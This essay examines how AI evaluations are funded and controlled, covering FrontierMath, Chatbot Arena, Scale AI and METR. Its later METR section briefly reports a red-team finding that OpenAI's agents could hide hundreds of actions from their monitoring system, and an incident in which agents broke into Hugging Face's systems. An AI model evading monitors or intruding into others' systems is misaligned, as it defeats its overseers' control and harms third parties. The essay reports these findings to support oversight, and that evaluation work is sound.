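# Funding AI evaluation so that no single developer controls its survival or its findings

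## Who pays for AI evaluations, and what a payer can control

An AI evaluation is a structured test or review of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its developer manages its risks. Researchers usually put a series of questions or scenarios to a system and analyse the responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes. They might test whether a model can break into a computer network, or whether it lies or takes actions that nobody asked for. Frontier developers (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose models) use the results to decide whether a model is ready for release and which requests it should refuse. They often report some results in a system card, the document on tests and risks that they publish with a model.

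Developers run most AI evaluations themselves. Nonprofits, other firms, university groups and government institutes run the rest as third-party evaluators. A third-party evaluator needs money, access to the model and permission to publish, and a developer that supplies any one of these can use it to shape or stop the work. The problem is how to pay for evaluation so that no single developer has that power.

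### What an evaluator needs, and who has it

AI evaluations rely on shared infrastructure, which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes as the computing power to run tests, access to the models, the test sets, the software for running and scoring them, and the funding and agreements that keep all this available over time. A funder can buy some of this on the open market, but not access to a model that hasn't been released. The developer has that model, the logs of how it behaved inside the company, and the staff who remember where it went wrong.

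*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) concludes that frontier companies largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party evaluations so far have given evaluators no access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether a company's internal safeguards are good enough. Participation is also voluntary, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that only a few developers take part and that a small number of specialised evaluators and government agencies do the work.

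Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said this is because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

### Why a useful test can go unfunded

Suppose a good test suite costs $10 million to build and is worth $4 million to each of five developers. It should be built, because together they would gain $20 million. But no developer will spend $10 million to gain $4 million, and each would rather wait for the others to pay, since developers can use a published suite whether or not they paid for it. Economists call such a suite a public good, and they call waiting for others to pay free-riding.

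Suppose one of the five values the suite at 12, perhaps because it has the most customers to reassure. It pays the whole 10 and still gains 2, and the other four benefit for free. The suite gets built, but the evaluator now has a pivotal funder, one whose withdrawal alone would close the project. If that funder asks to see the questions early or to approve the report, and the evaluator refuses, the funder can walk away and lose only its gain of 2, while the evaluator would lose the whole project.

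Sharing the bill can prevent any single developer from being pivotal. In the earlier example, five developers each value the suite at 4. If they pay 2 each and one leaves, the others pay 2.50. If a second leaves, the remaining three pay about 3.33, still less than 4. Only a third departure would end the suite. But every member can work out that leaving saves it 2 while the suite carries on. Anyone who proposes a common fund, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* does, therefore has to decide whether to make payment compulsory, which would turn the fund into a levy.

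Building the suite once isn't enough, either. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model what happens to a benchmark, a standard set of test items with a score, as models improve. They write the score as

$$s = q + \xi + \frac{\epsilon}{B}$$

where *q* is the model's true quality, *ξ* is systematic bias (the model has seen the questions before, for example), *ε* is random noise, and *B* is the benchmark's validity, its power to tell good models from better ones. The variance of the noise term is *σ²/B²*, so halving *B* quadruples it. And *B* does fall. An item tells models apart best when its difficulty sits close to what the best models can just about manage, so yesterday's hard questions become useless as models get better. Items also lose value as they leak into training data or as developers tune their models to them. Replacements have to come from scarce experts, and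 Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of each new item climbs faster and faster as difficulty rises.

In the model, a private producer captures only a fraction *α* of the social value, so it maximises *αV(B) − C(I)*, where *V* is the value to society, *C* the cost and *I* the investment. It therefore stops investing too early. In the five-developer example, each developer gets 4 of the 20, so *α* is 0.2 and a developer would skip any improvement worth less to society than five times its cost. The underinvestment follows almost directly from assuming that *α* is below 1, and the model doesn't measure how far below 1 it is. I find the part about wear on the benchmark more useful.

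A funder who pays for the first version of an evaluation suite keeps influence over the second version. If a funder sees the test items early, the suite becomes less informative for everyone else.

A developer that expects a bad result may prefer that the test not be run at all. The arithmetic leaves this out by treating the test as valuable to a developer whatever the result.

### Five questions about any arrangement

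Suppose an evaluator with six staff has a hundred exercises in breaking into practice computer networks, and a developer pays it to test an unreleased model on them. With the safety filters off and ten attempts at each exercise, the model completes 38. The developer's policy requires extra security and a delayed release for any score above 30. Nobody falsifies the score, but whether it has any effect depends on who holds five powers.

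1. Who can end the funding? The 38 came from an early version of the model. The developer lets the contract lapse, the staff find other jobs, and nobody repeats the test on the version that goes on sale.
2. Who chooses the methods? The developer asks for "realistic conditions", with the filters on and one attempt per exercise. The model completes 11. That is a correct answer to a different question, since a patient attacker would try again and look for a way round the filters.
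3. Who interprets the results? The developer writes in the system card that the model failed most of the exercises. It did: it failed 62.
4. Who can block publication? If the contract contains an approval right, the developer decides whether the report comes out at all, and can sit on it until the model has been on sale for months. A redaction right is narrower, covering only listed kinds of information in a report that will appear anyway. But if the list includes "security-sensitive results", the 38 can go too.
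5. Who can refuse access? The developer admits the evaluator for four days, enough for a third of the exercises, or invites somebody else next time.

A payer can often influence findings without using these powers. Adan and colleagues draw on Meredith Whittaker's account of "structural capture", in which researchers who depend on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them future access. If an evaluator softens a sentence for that reason, anyone checking whether the payer vetoed it will find no veto.

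Different parties can also hold these powers. METR, a nonprofit evaluator funded by donations, can test unreleased models only when their developers agree. Adan and colleagues similarly distinguish authority over an evaluation's design from authority over the infrastructure it runs on. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and the roles of ten government institutes in three joint tests. In one of those tests, in 2025, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and Britain led the exercise; there is no record of Kenya running a model. Across the African projects, evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure never reached more than partial independence. The sample is small, and the result follows partly from the definitions, because the framework counts secure access to infrastructure as part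 of independence. Still, the Kenyan case illustrates how much say an evaluator can have over the questions without being able to run the test.

### Who pays now

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), is the broadest count of who runs AI evaluations and who funds them. It lists every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards and traces each one to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Developers' own teams accounted for 68% of the 519 evaluations mapped, which leaves about 166 from outside, or a little over two per system card.

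The same few outside evaluators work with multiple developers, and some take money from developers they help to evaluate. The same small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources funds these evaluators. In one analysis, this concentration was significantly greater than chance allocation would produce.

That is good evidence of a narrow funding base but weaker evidence about control. A foundation that supports several evaluators may never ask any of them to change a word. To tell whether the evaluators depend on its money, one would need to see each one's accounts and ask what would close if the grant stopped. A count also gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a month's investigation. The authors caution that the network they can see contains only what evaluators and funders disclose. Because the count starts with system cards, which developers write, it may also miss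 cases where a developer turned an evaluator away or kept its report from coming out.

### AEF-1: the evaluators' own minimum terms

Evaluators have tried to set minimum conditions for calling their work independent. *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (AEF-1), by Conrad Stosz, Karson Elmgren, Charles Foster and others, is a standard and checklist written largely by people who have to work under it. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, released it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco, founded the Forum and chairs it. Stosz is Transluce's head of governance and a former acting director of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The launch speakers listed in Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* also included staff of METR, RAND and SecureBio,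 a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks.

Adan and colleagues summarise the standard for access and independence as follows. An evaluator needs at least the freedom to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally a view of its internal workings. It needs enough computing power and time to explore and repeat tests, and it must decide for itself the scope and methods of those tests and how to present the results. The developer under test must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest.

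SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1 and has adopted it, publishes which model configurations it had access to, for how long, and whether either limited its conclusions. It shows developers a draft so that they can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove a result because it is unflattering, and SecureBio tells readers whether any redaction affects the conclusions. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, but it discloses that money and never accepts funding that depends on the result. SecureBio therefore interprets the standard as allowing a developer to pay for an evaluation.

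Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio agreed to a test period of five business days and reduced the scope of its assessment, but it got only four days. The AEF-1 standard says 20 or more are often necessary. NPR reports that this is known because SecureBio filled in the standard's checklist. The standard let readers discount the result, but it didn't get SecureBio more time with the model.

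Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the Forum, thinks the standard has many loopholes. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes its checklist, on which evaluators state whether staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it can still answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman cites a METR assessment of Anthropic in which the checklist entry was "No" although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. He links to METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have told its readers about the talks, but this checklist question did not require it to.

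Bak-Coleman also points out that the clause on control covers only the developer under test, so it would not forbid a rival from controlling the evaluator. OpenAI named the company Goodfire as an assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let Goodfire continue as an assessor. Bak-Coleman grants that the public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traces financial and personnel ties between the Forum's twelve members and the AI industry.

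The drafters could easily fix the employment and competitor clauses. Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to answer. An evaluator that hopes to test a developer's next model has a reason to be lenient with the current one, and a standard that evaluators adopt voluntarily cannot require the developer to give them access again.

In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter to AI developers about embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. The letter calls for protection from retaliation, and for funding that evaluators can trust to continue after an unflattering finding. It would allow only time-limited redactions, on a short list of grounds such as security and privacy. It also calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer.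 Anthropic's first embedded partner, announced that same month, was the consulting firm Accenture, which already had a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses.

### Should evaluation be funded like other measurement?

Governments have long paid for shared measurement, such as reference standards that every laboratory can use and no manufacturer owns. The case for funding AI evaluation the same way is the public-good argument that if everyone benefits from a trustworthy test but no one will pay enough for it, public money should fill the gap. Esposito and Zhang want "sustained public or quasi-public investment", with independent governance, open procedures and a protected pool of live test items. The items need to stay secret because leaked items stop measuring anything. A public custodian can keep them from all developers, which will be hard for a custodian with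 one large customer.

In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched a programme along these lines. It is a closed testbed that evaluates models on data they have not seen, using common metrics and scoring (NIST, 2026). The results will be public, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). Developers therefore don't choose the method or decide whether to publish, but they volunteer their models, so they can still refuse access. The comparison with weights and measures is also limited, because a benchmark becomes less useful once developers have studied it. The public would therefore be taking on a continuing cost, and a later government could cut the funding.

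Developers can reasonably reply that they know their systems best and already do most of the testing. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessment as a way to confirm internal findings, add independent methods and supplement expertise "where appropriate". An internal team can test a model while it is still in training and ask its engineers about an odd result, while an outsider with four days can do neither. Expertise is also so scarce that competent evaluators will probably have crossed paths professionally with the companies, as the safety consultant Robin Bloomfield told NPR.

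This is a strong argument for developers to test early and often, and for public programmes not to duplicate that work. It is a much weaker argument for letting developers decide which results are published. The 68% in the ICML map is a share of evaluations, not of spending, and much of it is companies checking their own products, which they would have to do anyway. A developer working alone cannot produce a result that a sceptical outsider has reason to believe, whatever its budget. Developers left to themselves also cover some subjects poorly. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 developers' release reports with 248 third-party sources on matters such as bias, privacy and labour, and found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial.

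The choice need not be the same for every test. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes evaluations developed by governments, by contractors that governments commission, by third parties on grants, and by AI developers. It offers nine criteria for deciding who should develop a given evaluation, considering first who is capable and then who is suitable. A test that depends on detailed knowledge of one model might well go to that model's developer under these criteria. Someone else would still have to be free to rerun the test and publish the results.

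## FrontierMath: a mathematics benchmark paid for by OpenAI

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, has always been free to run its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, on any company's model and publish the score. But OpenAI owned the questions, and the public did not know OpenAI was involved until about six weeks after the launch.

### What OpenAI bought

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024. The problems were new and unpublished, so no model could have been trained on them. Fortune (2025) reports that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed a score of just over 25%.

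On the same day, a fifth version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. The first four versions had not mentioned the company, as a contractor on the project pointed out in a January 2025 LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email, to prevent leaks. Many did not know that OpenAI was paying for the benchmark and could see the problems.

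Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments under the post. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing who funded the work and that OpenAI could see much of the data. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- OpenAI can see the problems and solutions, except that for 50 problems, which Epoch was still finalising, it would get only the problem statements.
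- Epoch can test any model and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.
- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it in public. Epoch asked before the November launch and got permission only ahead of the o3 announcement.

The contract did allow Epoch to tell the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but Epoch told only some of them and never named the company. The contract therefore explains why Epoch didn't disclose the funding publicly, but only partly explains why it kept quiet with the mathematicians.

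Epoch had approached several other funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. One commenter on the LessWrong post roughly estimated from job advertisements that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. If that is about right, OpenAI got exclusive access to a leading mathematics test for an amount a foundation could have paid.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. In at least one evaluation since then, *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, Epoch disclosed that it was paid for the work and kept full editorial control. If Epoch had disclosed OpenAI's role before work began on FrontierMath, mathematicians could have declined to take part and readers could have treated the o3 score with more caution, but OpenAI would still have had the questions.

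### Why seeing the questions matters

Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Several commenters wanted the agreement in writing, and others replied that a written promise would still leave OpenAI free to use the problems in other ways.

A developer with a good in-house test can run it on the many trial versions of a model and pursue the ones that score best. Researchers call this validation. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* gives the example of a process reward model, a second model that grades the steps of a solution. A developer could use FrontierMath to check that the grader works, then use the grader to train its main model, without training on any FrontierMath problems.

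Choosing the best of many versions also inflates the score. Suppose a developer has 20 versions, each of which would solve 25% of an endless supply of similar problems. On a test of 290 problems, luck moves each score by a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{290}} \approx 0.025$$

or about 2.5 percentage points. If luck affects each version independently, the best of the 20 will on average score about 1.9 standard errors too high, at nearly 30%. No version is really better than 25%. (Versions of the same model tend to solve the same problems, so the real inflation would be smaller.)

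A hold-out set is meant to catch this. The evaluator withholds some problems, tests the finished model on both the withheld and the visible ones, and compares the scores. In the example, the winning version would drop to about 25% on problems that weren't used to choose it. The gap would probably be wider if the developer had trained on the visible problems.

When OpenAI announced o3's score, no hold-out set was ready. Besiroglu's comment described one as though it existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said Epoch was still developing it. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Glazer believed OpenAI's figure but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said the company had not used FrontierMath data "at all" to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor,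 o1.

In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released. The model solved about 10% of the problems, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, compared with the 25% that OpenAI had reported. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, called the result a reason to scrutinise AI benchmarks closely. The gap could have innocent explanations. OpenAI had said that its figure came from "aggressive" computing settings. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that the two tests may have used different sets of problems, one of 180 and one of 290. It also reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the earlier o3, called the released one a different model.

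Epoch's later comparisons give more direct evidence of whether access helped. They include Tier 4, an extra set of research-level problems that OpenAI also commissioned. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* group OpenAI's scores according to what the company had been able to see.

| Model and problems | Problems with solutions OpenAI had | Problems held out |
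|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Epoch found no evidence of over-fitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's scores, and neither of the gaps for GPT-5.4 Pro was statistically significant. But a hold-out set of 53 problems can detect only a large effect. The 10-point gap on Tiers 1–3 has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so it is compatible with no advantage or with one of more than 20 points. On Tier 4, both models did better on problems OpenAI had not seen, which suggests that those problems were easier. Such a difference in difficulty could hide a real advantage. The hold-out on Tiers 1–3 was also only partial, because OpenAI had the statements of all 290 problems and lacked solutions to only 53, which it could have hired people to solve.

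The scores of OpenAI's rivals are more reassuring. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a test in which Epoch's staff typed the Tier 4 problems into Google's system themselves and retrieved the answers, so Google's developers never saw the questions. The system solved 23 of 48, a record at the time. Anthropic also had no special access to the questions, which OpenAI owned. Its Claude Fable 5 still scored 88% on a corrected Tier 4 in June 2026, against about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

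Epoch has admitted that OpenAI's funding was hidden and that OpenAI had privileged access. Early critics also charged that OpenAI used this access to raise its scores. That remains unproven, but they had good reason to make the charge because nobody outside OpenAI could check at the time.

### The corrected version and the next benchmark

A hold-out set doesn't help if the answer key is wrong. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human review raised the count, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a new version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338. Most of the people who might have spotted the mistakes had been unable to see the problems, which were kept secret to prevent leaks.

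OpenAI also seems to have paid for some of the corrections to FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a 2026 "FrontierMath Data Audit" among Epoch's projects with OpenAI but gives no amount. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the corrected benchmark.

Three months after the correction, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

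Epoch had already started on a successor with different terms. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* consists of questions that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. A program called a verifier checks any proposed solution. Epoch alone owns the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the foundation Schmidt Sciences gave a grant for the pilot, and Epoch sells access to the verifiers on the same terms to every buyer, with no exclusive deals.

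Because Epoch owns the questions, it can refuse to grant the kind of exclusive access that OpenAI had before, but ownership doesn't bring in more customers. At the launch in July 2026, OpenAI was the only company that had bought access, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. Ownership also would not have ended the secrecy around the first benchmark, since an owner can still sign a confidentiality clause. Under the new terms, buyers must tell Epoch when a verifier accepts a solution, but the published terms don't cover failed attempts, so readers may not learn how many attempts a success took.

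Epoch's largest listed funder is now Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder rather than an AI developer. It gave about 96% by value of the donations that Epoch's funding page lists with a dollar figure, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch also lists paid work or other collaborations with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic but doesn't give the sums, so outsiders can't work out how much of its budget depends on them. Coefficient Giving is the most likely pivotal funder, based on the public figures. Epoch also holds some semiconductor and AI shares, which gives it a financial interest in the industry it measures.

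### Chatbot Arena: choosing which scores the public sees

A developer can shape a public ranking without paying for it or owning the questions, if it can test many models and publish only the best result. Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these "battles" into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength *θ* and assumes that

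$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

Two equally strong models each win half the time, and the stronger model's chance of winning rises with the difference in strength. The fitted strengths are estimates, so luck affects them as it affects a test score.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) covers about two million battles among 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers found that the site had let a few developers test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the best one. Meta tested 27 before its Llama 4 release. By the same arithmetic as before, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about two standard errors too high. To check that the effect was real, the researchers also ran simulations and entered private versions of their own.

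Testing more versions also gives a developer more data, because it can collect the requests that visitors type to its models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) together received under 30%. They also trained a model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the Arena share from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a test built from Arena requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is good evidence that Arena data can help a developer do well on Arena-like questions, but it doesn't show which developers trained that way.

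Singh and colleagues also counted 205 models that the site had retired without announcing it, 64% of them open-weight or open-source. The site's official list of retired models had 47 names. The ranking relies on chains of comparisons between models, so removing many models makes the remaining scores less reliable.

The paper discloses that many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the Arena, and that they began looking into the site because they thought it was showing one of their models too rarely. Their motive is a reason to check the work, and much of the battle data is public.

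After Cohere first complained, in November 2024, the Arena published a policy committing it to sample models consistently. When the paper came out, the organisers disputed it and replied that testing more often wasn't unfair, because any developer was welcome to submit more models. That would answer a complaint about favouritism if every developer knew about the offer, but Singh and colleagues say the policy was unstated. The statistical complaint would remain even if they all knew, because publishing the best of 27 attempts inflates a developer's score, and developers that could make only one attempt would look worse than they were.

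Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses. They want the site to cap it, perhaps at three versions per developer at a time, and to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions. This resembles registering drug trials before their results are known. The rule would have made the scores of Meta's other versions public. It would not cover tests that a developer runs on its own computers, as OpenAI could with most of FrontierMath, and it would leave the imbalance in data largely unchanged.

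### Buying the evaluator

In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Department of Commerce, chose Scale AI as the first outside company authorised to assess models on its behalf. Scale mainly sold training data for AI, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, so it could be assessing its own customers' models. Scale was to develop the tests jointly with the institute, which also gave it some say over them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 paper on private evaluators, puts Scale and Chatbot Arena in the same broad category because each hides some or all of its evaluation process.

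Participation was voluntary, and developers could choose whether to share their results with the government. Scale AI said this would make companies more willing to take part, but it also let developers keep bad results from the institute.

Meta later bought a large stake in Scale. A rival that wanted Scale, the government's chosen evaluator, to test an unreleased model would now have to show that model to a company partly owned by a competitor. Meta also now owned part of a firm that helped write tests its own models might take. The purchase doesn't prove that Meta interfered with any test, but it could be enough to keep rivals away.

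The second purchase affects far more evaluators. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models, test sets and evaluation software. Nvidia also makes AI models and sells chips to many of the companies whose models people evaluate with material from the site. It promised to keep the platform open. If it broke that promise, users would have little recourse unless the promise was in a contract that someone else could enforce.

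Open licences protect users better than a promise does. A typical open licence lets anyone copy, change and run software or a data set, and a new owner generally can't withdraw that permission for copies already released. If Hugging Face became more restrictive, evaluators could move openly licensed tools elsewhere, but they would have to pay for servers and maintain the tools, and the new owner could release later versions under stricter terms. Test questions that have to stay secret can't be openly licensed, but an evaluator can release the software that runs a test under an open licence and keep the questions in a hold-out set.

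Limits on sale would have suited Scale's case better. The institute could have written into its agreement that if a developer bought more than a set share of Scale, the company's authorisation would lapse and any unpublished test questions would return to the government. But investors pay less for a company that its most likely buyers can't buy, so the evaluator may have to rely more on its customers. Such a limit also wouldn't stop a developer from hiring the evaluator's best staff, and it would have made no difference to FrontierMath, because OpenAI got the questions by commissioning them and didn't need to buy Epoch.

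## METR: an evaluator paid by donors and admitted by agreement

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, so no developer can buy a stake in it as Meta did in Scale AI. It studies whether companies building AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, are on course to lose control of them. Donors fund METR, which accepts no payment for assessing these risks, although developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it free access to their models. METR's record is therefore good evidence of how much freedom an evaluator gains when developers don't pay it.

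### The donors

METR began inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and separated from it at the end of 2023. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $38 million for joint work with the research organisation RAND, of which about $17 million was for METR. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, so its share of the grant was more than a year's contributions, even if it arrived over several years. Without the grant, METR would probably have had to cut core work, which would make the Audacious Project a pivotal funder at the time, though the initiative collects from several donors.

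In August 2026, METR announced that it had received commitments of about $71 million in the previous six months, roughly five times its contributions in 2024. The supporters it names include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several pooled funds and Britain's AI Security Institute. A contract with the European AI Office brings in a small part of its income.

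The donor list gives names but no amounts, and a long list can include one donor who pays for nearly everything, as seems to be the case at Epoch AI. If METR's largest donor had promised $10 million of the $71 million, METR could lose that donor and scale back only a little. Losing a donor who had promised $50 million would force it to drop most of its plans. METR's *Why donate?* describes "a wide range of independent donors", which fits either case. METR could show how much it depends on its largest donor by publishing each donor's share.

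METR has become stricter about gifts from people who work for developers. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once described a policy that allowed them if the givers weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. METR now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company. The rule could cost METR a lot of money, because Anthropic is preparing to list on the stock market, and a listing would leave many employees with money to give away. Their gifts wouldn't be company money, but accepting them would make METR's budget depend partly on the share price of a company it assesses.

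### What free model use is worth

Developers normally charge by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes. METR describes the tokens it gets for free as "significant" but does not state their dollar value. For a rough comparison, Epoch AI received a $600,000 grant for its computing budget in July 2026. If METR used ten times that much in a year, its free tokens would be worth $6 million. It could pay that for several years out of $71 million, but it would have less to spend on staff.

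METR could still test public models if every company stopped giving it free tokens, but it would lose the ability to examine a model before release or to look at how a company uses one internally. METR lists 22 risk assessments and labels 19 of them as partnerships with developers. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models.

### What developers could remove from METR's reports

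METR's earliest tests, on GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, were informal trials under confidentiality agreements, and METR didn't have enough access for a proper evaluation. By August 2025, METR could tell readers what had been redacted from its report on GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions as details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report to OpenAI, and wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions.

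METR has also reviewed a series of reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose low risk. The first, in 2025, concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model might take on its own initiative. METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts and asked for more evidence, and both the report and the review went through several revisions (METR, 2025). METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust.

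METR again read the full text for its next review, in March 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives its opinion of each of five redactions, four of which Anthropic made to protect intellectual property. Readers still couldn't see the redacted passages, but they could learn whether METR thought there was a good reason to hide them.

Two months later METR published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which concludes that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that took the changes into account. This is the best evidence that METR's terms with Anthropic allowed it to publish unfavourable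 findings about the company.

The 2026 Frontier Risk Report extended the approach to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which let METR test internal models and see private evidence about whether the companies could lose control of their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public evidence METR could use in the public version. The companies had no other editorial control, according to METR's posts as collected in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, so METR had the final say on the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* adds that, except where noted, the companies held back nothing important to those conclusions.

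METR accepted weaker terms at OpenAI that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to attack the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary more than two months later. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

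In the same weeks, METR and Redwood investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recounts that they could not query the model involved and had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Reuters reports that a planned two-day visit became six days over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps.

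OpenAI could also redact non-public information from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report opens with a statement that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. METR and Redwood also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after comments from OpenAI, but they stood by the findings. Readers can see where text was redacted but not where the emphasis changed, so they have to take METR's word that the edits did no harm.

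### The negotiations of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators more freedom. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

In private talks, however, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Reuters also saw a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

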